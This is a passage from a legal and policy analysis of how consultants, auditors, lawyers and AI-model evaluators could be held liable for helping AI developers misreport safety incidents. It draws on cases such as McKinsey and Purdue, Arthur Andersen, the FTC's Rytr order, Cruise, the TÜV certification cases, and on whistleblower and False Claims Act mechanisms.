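McKinsey settled in December 2024, eleven years after its 2013 engagement with Purdue. It agreed to pay $650 million, stop working on controlled substances and tighten its compliance procedures. It also signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but drop them if the company keeps its promises. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2024) lists earlier settlements over the Purdue work that total $989.9 million, bringing the overall total to about $1.64 billion. McKinsey (2024) accepted responsibility and said it should not have done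 sales and marketing work for Purdue.

McKinsey was the first management consulting firm to face criminal accountability for advice that led to a client's crimes, according to Legal Newsline's *Justice Department resolves case against McKinsey over Purdue Pharma consulting*. The case is useful for judging advisers to AI developers because McKinsey did not make or sell the drug, and its clients' customers did not see its advice. The comparison is limited, though, because the advice was about selling a product, not misreporting its safety. The charge over destroyed records is a closer match. A contractor that deleted the altered logs to frustrate a federal investigation would run a similar risk, whether or not its earlier silence was illegal.

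The settlement also raises the objection that governments depend on the firms they police. The Lever's *The McKinsey Opioid Consultants Who Got Away* notes that the Biden administration requested more than $70 billion for consulting work in its 2024 budget, although federal contracts with McKinsey itself had shrunk. According to the deferred prosecution agreement, a McKinsey subsidiary had signed another one eight days earlier, over violations of the law against bribing foreign officials. Neither fact proves that prosecutors were lenient because the government needed consultants, and the $650 million settlement was large. But a firm that can defer two prosecutions in eight days may come to see such agreements as an ordinary cost of business.

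AI regulators could become more directly dependent on outside evaluators. An agency that relies on an evaluator to test models or explain an incident would lose that help if it accused the evaluator of lying. It would lose less if it employed some testers of its own.

### When the auditor is one of very few

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited Enron. In March 2002 the Justice Department indicted it for obstruction of justice over the destruction of Enron documents. Clients left before the trial began. A jury convicted Andersen in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron.

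In 2005 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction because the trial judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then little of the firm remained, and large companies had four major auditors to choose from instead of five.

The indictment itself did the damage, so the prosecution could not easily have been reversed in time to prevent it. Opponents of private suits told GAO that an indictment alone could amount to "a professional death sentence" for a helper, and they offered this as proof that public enforcement deters. Public enforcement does deter, but a prosecutor who expects an indictment to destroy a firm may decide not to indict.

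IAV shows that a felony conviction need not end a company. Its customers were buying engineering, and they could keep buying it while a monitor oversaw the firm. An accusation of dishonesty does far more harm to an auditor, which sells trust in its signature and usually needs official permission to work. AI evaluators are closer to auditors like Andersen in this respect.

Firms that test frontier models for dangerous capabilities may also be harder to replace. If only a handful can do this work, removing one could delay safety work at several developers at once. The firm knows that prosecutors are aware of this, and may take more risks as a result.

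One expert whom GAO cites proposed capping gatekeepers' liability at $2 million for an individual and $50 million for a public corporation. He argued that gatekeepers are relatively easy to deter because they earn only a small fraction of what the client gains from the fraud, and that a gatekeeper's failure is more disruptive when few firms do the work. He was writing about private suits, but his reasoning also applies to state penalties. A $50 million cap could still bankrupt a small evaluator, so a legislature would do better to tie the cap to the firm's revenue.

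Prosecutors can also charge the people responsible without charging the firm. Elling's plea is an example, though he admitted to destroying documents, not to giving the advice. If an evaluator removed one result at a client's request, the state could pursue the manager who agreed and require the firm to accept a monitor, while its other staff continued testing. This works only if investigators can show who knew, and in a large audit firm that knowledge may be spread across several people.

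### The FTC's theory about supplying the means to deceive

The fifth premise, that officials can decline weak cases, depends on who the officials are. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, is a good test because it recently reversed its position on an AI company.

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts in commerce. Courts have long held that those who give others the means to mislead the public violate Section 5 themselves, a theory the FTC calls "means and instrumentalities". Because the supplier is itself a violator, the FTC does not need a statute that mentions aiding, which the investors in *Central Bank* lacked.

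The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* recognizes at least three situations in which the theory may apply:

- a supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, and they use it on consumers;
- a supplier provides a product or service that is inherently deceptive;
- a supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use a product or service to violate Section 5.

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a feature that generated customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had given its users the means to deceive consumers, since some of them had produced hundreds or even thousands of reviews. Rytr settled, and that December the commissioners approved an order banning it from offering any service for generating reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented.

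Ferguson later became chairman. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its past orders and try to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC set aside the Rytr order, with Rytr's consent, on December 22, 2025 (Reed Smith, *Rewriting Rytr*). The five-seat commission had only two members at the time, both Republicans (Broadband Breakfast).

The FTC's legal reasoning was respectable. The original complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review or that Rytr knew of one, and the tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a real customer to edit. The FTC warned in its order that the original theory would apply equally to makers of pencils and printers. The U.S. Supreme Court raised a similar concern in *Taamneh* about telephone companies and mail carriers.

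However, Rytr's conduct had not changed in the year between the two decisions, while the commission's membership and its instructions from the White House had. Even if the first decision was wrong, this suggests that a helper's liability under this theory depends partly on an election. The same problem exists in the states, since voters in California, New York and Illinois elect their attorneys general. An elected official may also prefer to sue a famous developer rather than an evaluator that few voters have heard of.

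Hinch Newman's *Restrictions Imposed on Use of FTC “Means and Instrumentalities” Liability* suggests that the reversal may have significantly limited the theory. The reversal probably matters less for helpers who do custom work. If an evaluator knowingly removes an alarming result from a test write-up, the write-up is not a general-purpose tool like a pencil. The third situation seems to apply if the evaluator has reason to know that the developer will use the write-up to mislead customers.

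This theory may put the publicist at greater risk than the law of aiding does. She wrote false marketing material, and the FTC does not mention knowledge in its description of the first situation. The agency would still have to show that her statement was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. The lawyer could reply that his false notice went to state agencies and that no consumer saw it.

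For a first violation of Section 5, the FTC usually has to obtain an order against the company and can seek civil penalties only if the company later violates the order. An evaluator caught once might therefore pay nothing, though the order would be public and the evaluator's other clients would read it.

### The FTC's inquiry into AI laboratories

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

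The FTC's inquiry seems to concern one third party, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, name it alongside the two developers. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, which relays a Reuters report, also reports that the FTC is expected to examine METR.

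None of these reports accuses METR of misreporting anything. The FTC may want METR's records only as evidence about the developers. The agency has not said whether it has found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

The FTC has since subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing materials. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports, citing an unnamed source, that the agency will also send demands to third-party AI companies. If the agency obtained an evaluator's records, its staff could compare what the evaluator found with what the developer told the public and identify a test result the developer had left out. Investors and customers could not make that comparison before filing a lawsuit.

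The FTC would find it harder to sue METR than to question it. The agency can demand documents from almost anyone, but it can generally enforce Section 5 only against organizations that operate for their own or their members' profit. A genuine nonprofit could challenge its jurisdiction. Since some evaluators are nonprofits and others are companies, the FTC might be able to sue one evaluator but not another for the same lie.

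The inquiry also shows why people disagree about political direction. Ferguson started it before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so he was not merely reacting to news of the attack. But he belongs to a White House task force on AI that, in Engadget's judgment, seems more interested in the industry's leadership than in regulating it. His decisions about METR or any other helper will be hard to separate from his role on the task force.

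### State consumer law

Every state has a consumer-protection law that resembles Section 5, and attorneys general can generally enforce these laws without showing that a particular consumer relied on the deception. Engadget reported that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under such laws the day before the FTC's subpoenas became public.

These laws avoid the main weakness of the AI statutes because they do not apply only to AI developers. California's Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the Attorney General sue any person who commits repeated fraud or illegality in business. An auditor that knowingly published a false certification would be an obvious target under either law. California could also use its law against a registered auditor when the agency that runs the state's registry refers a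 violation.

Helpers who make no statements of their own are harder to pursue, because a court may ask whether they engaged in the deceptive practice themselves or only assisted someone else's. New York's statute looks the most promising against the lawyer, particularly if he drafted a false notice every quarter. He would argue that the notices were the developer's acts, and the state would reply that deceiving regulators had become part of his own business.

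### Federal false-statement and aiding statutes

Criminal law deals with helpers more directly. The federal aiding rule that Mexico invoked against the gun makers is section 2 of the federal criminal code, which also covers anyone who "counsels" or "induces" an offense. It applies to federal crimes in general, so prosecutors can use it even if the law the client broke does not mention aiding.

The most relevant crime is probably making a false statement under section 1001 of the same code. A person who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction faces up to five years in prison in most cases. The statement does not have to deceive anyone or cause a loss.

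Developers send their incident reports to states, and a false notice to California's emergency services office would not normally be a federal matter. A false answer to the FTC would be a federal matter, so a lawyer who knowingly drafted one for a developer could be prosecuted for aiding the offense. This exposure would widen if Illinois designated federal standards that required reports to a federal agency, because section 1001 would apply to those reports.

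Section 2 also covers anyone who willfully causes another person to do something that would be a crime if they had done it themselves. If an evaluator invents a passing result and an honest developer includes it in a report to a federal agency, the evaluator could be guilty of causing the false statement, even though ordinary aiding would not apply.

For notices that go only to a state, prosecutors would have to turn to state criminal law. New York makes it a crime to offer a public office a written document for its records while knowing that the document contains false information, and it also punishes anyone who intentionally helps. The lawyer's conduct in the invented case fits this law well. The evaluator would be guilty only if it knew about the notice and meant to help with it, and the contractor did nothing except keep quiet.

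## Lawsuits by investors, customers and injured people

Prosecutors and attorneys general can punish a helper, but a fine usually goes to the government rather than to the customer who bought an unsafe service or the person it injured. Both can already sue over a false safety report if an older legal rule covers their loss.

Supporters of private enforcement argue that plaintiffs add money and lawyers to the state's limited supply, can sue no matter who holds office, win compensation for victims, and uncover hidden facts. Each premise is partly true, and if all four hold, a helper whom the attorney general ignores may still have to answer for a lie.

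### What private suits add and what they cost

Plaintiffs' lawyers often work for a share of what they recover, so they look for wrongdoing that a busy agency would miss. But they can also make money from weak cases. Suppose a customer with a 5 percent chance of winning sues an evaluation firm for $20 million, and the firm would spend $2 million on its defense. With expected damages of $1 million, fighting the case would cost the firm $3 million on average. It would save money by settling for anything less than that, even though it would probably win in court.

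In 1995, Congress tried to discourage such suits in securities cases. An investor who alleges fraud must now describe specific facts that strongly suggest scienter, and usually can't demand documents until a judge lets the case proceed. These rules screen out many weak suits, but also some good ones whose evidence is still in the defendant's files. Even when the investor gets documents, the parties often settle and keep them confidential.

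A change of administration would not have ended a private suit against Rytr, because the White House does not direct private lawyers. But these lawyers choose cases by what they expect to collect, so they have little reason to sue a small evaluator with little insurance, however guilty it is. An attorney general with a small staff has a similar preference for rich defendants, so adding private plaintiffs may produce more suits against developers and few against those who help them.

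When shareholders win damages from a company, its current shareholders ultimately bear the cost. Someone who owns an index fund may belong to both groups and end up poorer after legal fees. This is much less of a problem when shareholders sue a helper, because an auditor or a law firm pays with its own money or its insurer's. Federal securities law bars investors from suing silent helpers, which blocks a kind of suit that would bring shareholders money from outside the company.

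Compensation for the worst accidents comes too late and falls far short of the losses. An evaluator with $10 million of insurance could cover only 1 percent of a $1 billion disaster. If a false report makes an accident more likely but no accident happens, nobody has an ordinary loss to sue over, although many people bore the risk.

### Investors

An investor who sues for securities fraud must generally prove reliance and causation as well as scienter. Causation means the investor lost money because of what the statement concealed, for example when the share price fell after the truth came out. If the shares trade on an efficient public market, courts presume reliance because the price reflects what the company has told the public. An investor in a privately held AI developer has to prove reliance directly, perhaps by showing that the developer's safety report was part of the sales pitch.

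State fraud law may let investors sue someone who knowingly aided the deception. But a 1998 federal statute blocks most large class actions brought under state law over nationally traded shares, and few small shareholders lose enough to make suing alone worthwhile. A venture fund that put $100 million into a private developer could afford to sue the developer's lawyer or auditor on its own.

Investors filed seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, fifteen in 2024 and sixteen in 2025, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*. Many allege that companies exaggerated their AI's abilities, which is different from hiding incidents. A case about self-driving cars is closer to incident reporting.

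In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian and dragged her roughly 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. The public learned the full account only after California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permit. Investors sued both companies and several executives, and in March 2025 a federal judge in Michigan let key claims proceed. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) explains that the judge compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record, and that the gaps were enough to support allegations that the statements were false and made with scienter.

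The three lawyers expect the same comparison to become possible for AI companies that file incident reports. Because those reports are confidential, the first such suits will probably follow a leak or a government case.

Two other rulings favored the companies. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) describes how a California judge dismissed a suit against GitLab, a software company, partly because it had hedged its claims with phrases such as "we believe". Three former employees alleged that GitLab's AI fell short but could not name a feature that had underperformed. In December 2025, the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit over Tesla's autonomous driving technology. Tesla had warned that the technology was complex and changing, and the judges thought this weakened the inference that it had missed its deadlines through fraud.

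As in *Omnicare*, such phrasing would not protect a developer that wrote "we believe our monitoring has never failed" after watching it fail.

None of these three rulings, as the article describes them, involved a claim against an outside adviser. Quinn Emanuel writes that "gatekeepers have been named" in AI-disclosure matters but gives no example, and the defendants in the government cases it describes are companies and their executives. In one, prosecutors and the SEC accuse Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. Contractors in a Philippine call center allegedly placed the orders by hand. Saniger has pleaded not guilty. If the allegations are true, the contractors' work made the deception possible, but they may not have known what he was telling investors.

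### Business customers and the careless auditor

Suppose that, in the invented case, a hospital group reads the published summary of the clean audit and then builds its scheduling system on the developer's model. A year later the hidden monitoring failure becomes public, and the group spends $3 million replacing the model. Nobody has been hurt, so its loss is purely financial.

The auditor knew that its certification was false, so the hospital group could sue it for fraud. The group would have to prove that it reasonably relied on the audit summary and that it would not have bought the service if the auditor had told the truth. An email in which its managers discussed the audit before signing the contract would help a great deal. The group would lose if its managers first heard of the audit after the scandal.

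If the auditor did not lie but never looked at the monitoring logs, the hospital group would have to sue for negligence. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to be careful toward the person who was harmed. An auditor clearly owes that duty to its client, but American courts have disagreed for almost a century about whether it owes the duty to anyone else.

The classic case is *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, which New York's highest court decided in 1931. Touche, an accounting firm, certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Company, and supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders. The balance sheet put Stern's net worth at more than $1 million. But Stern was insolvent, and its employees had invented roughly $700,000 of sales that the auditors failed to check. Ultramares relied on the certificate to lend Stern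 money and lost it when Stern went bankrupt.

Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected the negligence claim because he feared that one careless slip would expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he let Ultramares pursue its fraud claim at a new trial. The accountants had certified that the balance sheet agreed with Stern's books, and a jury could find that they had no real knowledge of whether it did. Someone who claims to know something without having checked it may therefore be guilty of fraud, even without knowing that the claim is false.

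That part of the ruling would help the hospital group if the auditor wrote "we reviewed the monitoring logs" without opening them, because that is more than negligence. If the auditor opened the logs but misread them, the hospital group would have only a negligence claim, which it would almost certainly lose in New York unless it had dealt with the auditor in some way.

The American Law Institute later proposed a middle position in section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. A professional who carelessly supplies false information for use in business is liable to a limited group of people outside the client relationship. The professional must intend the information to guide that group, or know that the client intends this. The loss must also come from the transaction the professional had in mind, or one much like it.

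California's Supreme Court adopted this rule for auditors in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992). Osborne Computer, which made an early portable computer, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Arthur Young approved accounts that showed a profit of $69,000 on sales of more than $68 million. An expert for the plaintiffs later estimated that the company had actually lost more than $3 million. Osborne went bankrupt in 1983, and a jury awarded $4.3 million to people who had invested in it.

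The court overturned the award. It held that only a client can sue an auditor for ordinary negligence in an audit. People whom the auditor meant to influence can sue over careless false statements under section 552, and anyone who reasonably and foreseeably relied on the report can sue if the auditor lied. The majority pointed out that investors and lenders can protect themselves, for example by paying for their own investigation. Before buying the service, the hospital group could similarly ask the auditor for a letter agreeing that the group may rely on the report. An auditor that signed the letter would know exactly who was relying on the report.

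Without a letter, the hospital group is one of thousands of possible readers of a web page, so it probably falls outside the limited group that section 552 covers. But under a wider rule in the same section, anyone with a public duty to provide information can be liable to the whole class of people the duty protects. Illinois requires the audit and the publication of a summary, so the hospital group could claim to belong to that class. The auditor would reply, with what seems the stronger argument, that Illinois puts the duty to obtain and publish an audit on the developer, and that legislators wanted to protect the public from catastrophes, not customers from bad purchases.

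Whether an auditor was careless or knowingly lied therefore affects who can sue, and it can also affect who pays. Professional liability insurance typically excludes deliberate fraud, so a plaintiff who proves that a small auditor lied may win a larger judgment but collect less of it. For this reason, plaintiffs often allege both fraud and negligence.

### Injured bystanders

A person injured by an AI model will probably never have read a safety report, but the injured person doesn't always have to be the one who relied on it. Courts are also more willing to recognize a duty of care when carelessness causes bodily injury.

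Section 324A of the Restatement covers someone who agrees to provide a service that protects other people, such as inspecting an elevator for its owner. A careless inspector can be liable to an injured passenger if the carelessness increased the danger, if the inspector took over a safety duty that the owner owed to passengers, or if the owner or the passenger relied on the inspection. An evaluator that tests a model for dangerous behavior and carelessly passes it is in a similar position if the developer keeps the model running because of that result.

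This claim against the evaluator is harder to prove if the developer was dishonest. A developer that already knew about the danger did not rely on the evaluator's clean result, and would probably have kept using the model whatever the evaluator wrote. The injured person would have to show that a truthful report would have made someone else intervene, perhaps a regulator or a large customer. Someone who knowingly helped the developer might still be liable for aiding its wrong, but the plaintiff must then connect the injury to that wrong.

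Certifiers of physical products have faced such claims for years. Two German companies, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV SÜD, approved products that later harmed many people. In TÜV Rheinland's case, the manufacturer deceived the certifier. TÜV SÜD is accused of approving a dam that its own staff had reason to doubt.

### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants around the world for almost two decades. TÜV Rheinland certified that they met European safety rules. In 2010, investigators discovered that PIP had been passing off cheap industrial silicone as a much more expensive medical product, and the company closed that year. According to DW's *TÜV liable in PIP trial*, PIP had put the industrial gel into hundreds of thousands of implants, which later ruptured.

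PIP had hidden the industrial silicone from its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. French courts convicted PIP's executives, and the final criminal ruling recognized TÜV Rheinland as a victim of their fraud, according to Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*. A certifier that didn't know about the fraud could not have knowingly aided it. Women with the implants and some of the implants' distributors sued TÜV Rheinland for negligence instead.

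TÜV Rheinland replied that European rules required it to check PIP's procedures, not to test the finished implants, a position it repeats in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*. French judges disagreed about this. A lower court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013 and ordered it to pay millions of euros. An appeals court cleared it in July 2015, which meant hundreds of women would have to return the money they had received, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). In October 2018, Reuters reported that France's highest court had thrown out the 2015 ruling and ordered a new hearing.

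In February 2021, appeal judges in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). With more than 13,000 women in the case, that comes to at least €39 million. The judges found that a careful certifier should have noticed that PIP had bought far too little gel from its only authorized supplier to fill the implants it was making.

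France's highest court has since confirmed that TÜV Rheinland failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, which calls the ruling a further step toward compensating tens of thousands of women. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) reports that in two 2024 rulings the same court held that a certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, that could have revealed the defect.

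A certifier can therefore be a victim of the manufacturer's fraud and still owe money to the people it injured. American courts need not follow the French courts, but the gel records suggest a practical test of carelessness that would also work for AI. An auditor could compare the number of test runs evaluators billed with the number in the developer's risk summary. If the developer paid for 40 runs and reported 31, a careful auditor would ask about the other nine.

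### The dam that TÜV SÜD declared stable

On January 25, 2019, a dam holding back mining waste collapsed at an iron mine owned by the mining company Vale near Brumadinho, Brazil. The mud killed 272 people, including two unborn children. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary had declared the dam stable four months earlier, according to iG's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026).

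A dam's safety factor is its strength divided by the load on it, and a dam with a factor of 1.0 is on the point of failing. The subsidiary's certification relied on a factor of 1.09, a margin of 9 percent, according to Folhapress' *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026). Müller-Hoff (2020), in *Was the Brumadinho dam failure caused by a "normalisation of deviance"?*, writes that this was below the recognized international minimum and that the certifier approved the dam by lowering the minimum it required. She works for the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), which supports a criminal complaint over the collapse. But a committee that Vale itself created found that the certifier's scientific source was never meant to set such minimums.

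The same committee looked at Vale's business relationship with TÜV SÜD. Jasi, in *Vale knew Brazil dam was unstable more than a decade before collapse*, reports that Vale allegedly pressed TÜV SÜD at a meeting to certify the dam, and that a design contract between the two companies was dated the next day. Experts cited by Mind the Gap (2020) say that Vale had already dismissed two companies that refused to certify it. Brazilian prosecutors obtained internal emails from May 2018 that they believe suggest TÜV SÜD employees knew the dam was unstable and gave in to Vale. According to Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026), the plaintiffs also cite documents in which employees warned that they could lose Vale's business if they refused the certificate.

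TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. It says that the dam was stable when its subsidiary certified it, that the certificates followed Brazilian law and technical standards, and that a government inspection in November 2018 found no safety problem. It also says that the German parent company had no part in issuing the certificates. Vale has defended itself by pointing to the certificate, while TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary has replied that a dam's owner remains responsible for its safety. An AI developer and its auditor could easily blame each other in the same way.

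If the emails prove that employees knew the dam was unsafe, those employees are in nearly the same position as the auditor in the invented case. If the engineers sincerely thought a safety factor of 1.09 was enough, the claim is only that they were careless.

#### Would a refusal have saved anyone?

Mine operators in Brazil must file a stability declaration twice a year and stop operating any dam that doesn't have one. The plaintiffs therefore argue that refusing to certify the dam would have led to restrictions, warnings and evacuations. This causation argument works even if Vale already knew the dam's true condition, because Vale still needed the certificate. TÜV SÜD replies that nobody has conclusively shown a causal link between its certification and the collapse.

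Someone injured by an AI model would find that argument much harder to make. Illinois will require an annual audit, but it doesn't require a developer to stop using a model after a bad result. A dishonest auditor could plausibly claim that the developer would have kept using the model even after an honest audit. A law that made a clean audit a condition of releasing a model would strengthen injured people's claims against auditors, even if it didn't mention lawsuits.

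#### Where the cases stand

Relatives and survivors sued TÜV SÜD in Munich, where the court is applying Brazilian law to their claims. The plaintiffs, now 1,456 individuals and two towns, want more than €600 million in total. The judges heard from an expert on Brazilian law in May 2026 and began questioning TÜV SÜD's engineers on December 2, with further sessions scheduled for December 3 and 10. iG expects more hearings in the first half of 2027 and a decision later that year at the earliest, though the plaintiffs' lawyer told Folhapress in May that he hoped for a judgment by the middle of the year.

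In Brazil, hearings in the criminal case against Vale, TÜV SÜD and people who worked for them began in February 2026, with sessions planned until May 2027, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Justiça inicia audiências sobre rompimento de barragem em Brumadinho* (2026). Costa's *Brumadinho* (2026) reported in June that a higher court was considering requests that could void the proceedings. The proceedings were still under way in December, when one of the engineers testifying in Munich said he was a defendant, according to dpa's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien*.

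ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* reports that Munich prosecutors have been investigating since 2019 but had charged nobody by December 1, 2026, and that their time limit expires in January 2029. The prosecutors blame the delay on the size of the case and the difficulty of obtaining and translating Brazilian documents. The private suit has brought TÜV SÜD's engineers before a judge, which supports the premise that plaintiffs can act while officials hesitate. But the suit has not been fast, and some of its most important evidence came from Brazilian prosecutors.

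### Why the AI laws leave private plaintiffs out

None of the three AI laws includes a reason why only the attorney general can enforce it. The states probably chose this partly by copying one another. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes how New York aligned its law with California's and Illinois used nearly identical enforcement provisions. OpenAI endorsed this shared approach as the basis for a national standard. The bills might have lost some of that support if they had included a private right of action, because businesses usually oppose private suits more strongly than almost anything else in a regulatory bill.

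Illinois legislators also had a recent example of how expensive private suits can become. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent, for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs need not show actual harm, and it ruled in 2023 that every scan counts as a separate violation. White Castle, a hamburger chain whose employees scanned their fingers at work, estimated it could owe more than $17 billion. In 2024, legislators limited each person to a single recovery.

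Supporters of private suits can argue from the same history that a law may go unused for years when only a public official can enforce it. Users who sued Facebook under the Illinois law won a $650 million settlement. Texas had a similar law that only its attorney general could enforce, and no attorney general sued under it until 2022, more than a decade after its enactment. Opponents would answer that the Texas suit recovered $1.4 billion from the same company.

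Opponents also argue that the threat of lawsuits could make safety reports less useful. The AI laws are supposed to make developers publish specific information, but a specific statement is easier to attack in court than a vague one. In the Cruise case, the judge let investors challenge the claim that the cars had "Level 4 autonomy", a technical term with a published definition, but not the claim that they were "fully driverless". In their article on the new AI laws, Pao and colleagues therefore advise companies to prefer plain, nontechnical language in public statements. If developers took the same approach to their safety reports, readers would learn less from them. A good-faith exception reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a developer might have to go to trial to prove its good faith.

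California's legislators were evidently willing to allow private suits over AI when a particular person gets hurt. In the same year as SB 53, they enacted SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that lets an injured user sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. By contrast, a false incident notice deceives a state agency, and in most cases no individual could show a loss.

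That is a good reason not to let anyone who dislikes a safety report sue over it. It is a weaker reason to exclude people who suffer a real injury, especially when the defendant is a helper who lied, since the three laws don't let the attorney general collect a penalty from that helper either. A legislature could create a narrow right for people with a bodily injury or a documented financial loss to sue defendants who knew the report was false. It could also let plaintiffs use the confidential incident file, with dangerous technical details removed, once a judge finds that they have a plausible case. The hospital group and the injured bystander could then sue the lawyer who wrote the false notice, although they would still have to prove that an honest notice would have prevented their loss.

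## Whistleblower awards, qui tam suits and citizen suits

The hospital group and the injured bystander can't see the drafts, messages and test logs that would prove what a helper knew. The people who can see them usually work for the developer or the helper. American law has three ways to combine private people's knowledge with the government's power to punish. An award program pays an informant after the government wins a case. A qui tam suit lets a private person sue in the government's name for a share of the recovery. A citizen suit lets almost anyone enforce a public law if the government has been warned and has not acted.

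### How the SEC pays for tips

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower program in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A successful tip goes through four steps:

1. Someone voluntarily sends the SEC information that it does not already have. The informant can stay anonymous by using a lawyer.
2. SEC staff decide whether to investigate and whom to sue. The informant has no control over the case.
3. If the case leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice, and the informant has 90 days to claim an award.
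4. The SEC pays 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects. It pays more for information that helped more, and less to someone who took part in the wrong or delayed unreasonably.

Suppose a tester at an evaluation firm knows that her manager deleted a result to help a developer deceive its investors. She could report both companies to the SEC. If the SEC collected $8 million from the developer and $2 million from the evaluation firm, her award would be between $1 million and $3 million.

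The program limits when people whose job is to find misconduct can collect awards. An accountant who discovers a client's fraud during a required audit generally can't collect for reporting the client, but she can collect for reporting her own firm's violations. Lawyers usually can't collect for revealing what a client told them in confidence. A state that wanted tips about helpers could copy the rule for accountants, because junior auditors are among the few people who would know that a senior auditor had lied.

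California could not copy the SEC's figures, though. SB 53's penalty is capped at $1 million per violation, so a case over a single violation would never exceed the SEC's threshold. Even without the threshold, the largest possible award in such a case would be $300,000. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but an employee who expected to lose that much would have no financial reason to come forward for $300,000.

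### Suing in the government's name

The False Claims Act of 1863 lets the federal government recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each violation, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money. Either the Attorney General or a private person, called a relator, can sue. *United States of America v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (Branch, 2026) describes the procedure. The relator files the complaint under seal, which keeps it secret for at least 60 days while the government decides whether to join. If the government joins, it runs the case; otherwise, the relator can continue alone.

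Under the False Claims Act, the relator gets 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government joins the suit and 25 to 30 percent if it does not, according to National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act* (2025). Mondaq's *Previewing Appellate Arguments On Whether The False Claims Act's Qui Tam Provisions* reports that relators filed 15,246 of the 21,480 cases (71 percent) between the Act's 1986 amendments and September 2022, and that those relator-filed cases brought in more than $50 billion.

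The Act is unusually useful against helpers because it also applies to anyone who knowingly "causes" another party to present a false claim or makes a false record material to one. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth, so a relator doesn't have to prove the actual knowledge that tort claims for aiding usually require.

A third party can also be liable when its client is innocent. In *United States v. Bornstein* (1976), a subcontractor sold falsely labeled electron tubes to a company that built them into radio kits for the Army. The company billed the government without knowing the labels were false, and the subcontractor was liable for causing the false claims. An evaluator that invents a passing result for an honest developer is not liable under ordinary aiding law, but it would be in the subcontractor's position if the developer then billed a federal agency for a model that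 had to pass the test.

### When a false safety report becomes a false claim

A false notice to California's emergency services office is not a request for money, so it is not a false claim by itself. The Act also covers people who avoid an obligation to pay the government. A developer that hides an incident may avoid a penalty, but courts have generally not treated a fine that nobody has yet imposed as an obligation.

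That changes when the government is a customer. Suppose a federal agency pays the developer in the invented case $2 million a month to use its model, under a contract that requires it to report any failure of its monitoring. The developer hides the failure and keeps sending invoices. If it lied to win the contract, a relator can argue that the lie makes every later invoice false. If the lying began afterward, the relator can rely on *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that an invoice can be fraudulent if it describes specific goods or services but omits the seller's breach of a requirement material to payment.

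Materiality is a demanding test. If the agency learned of the monitoring failure and kept paying in full, the developer would have strong evidence that the failure was not material. A general promise to obey all applicable laws would also give the relator a weaker case than a clause about monitoring.

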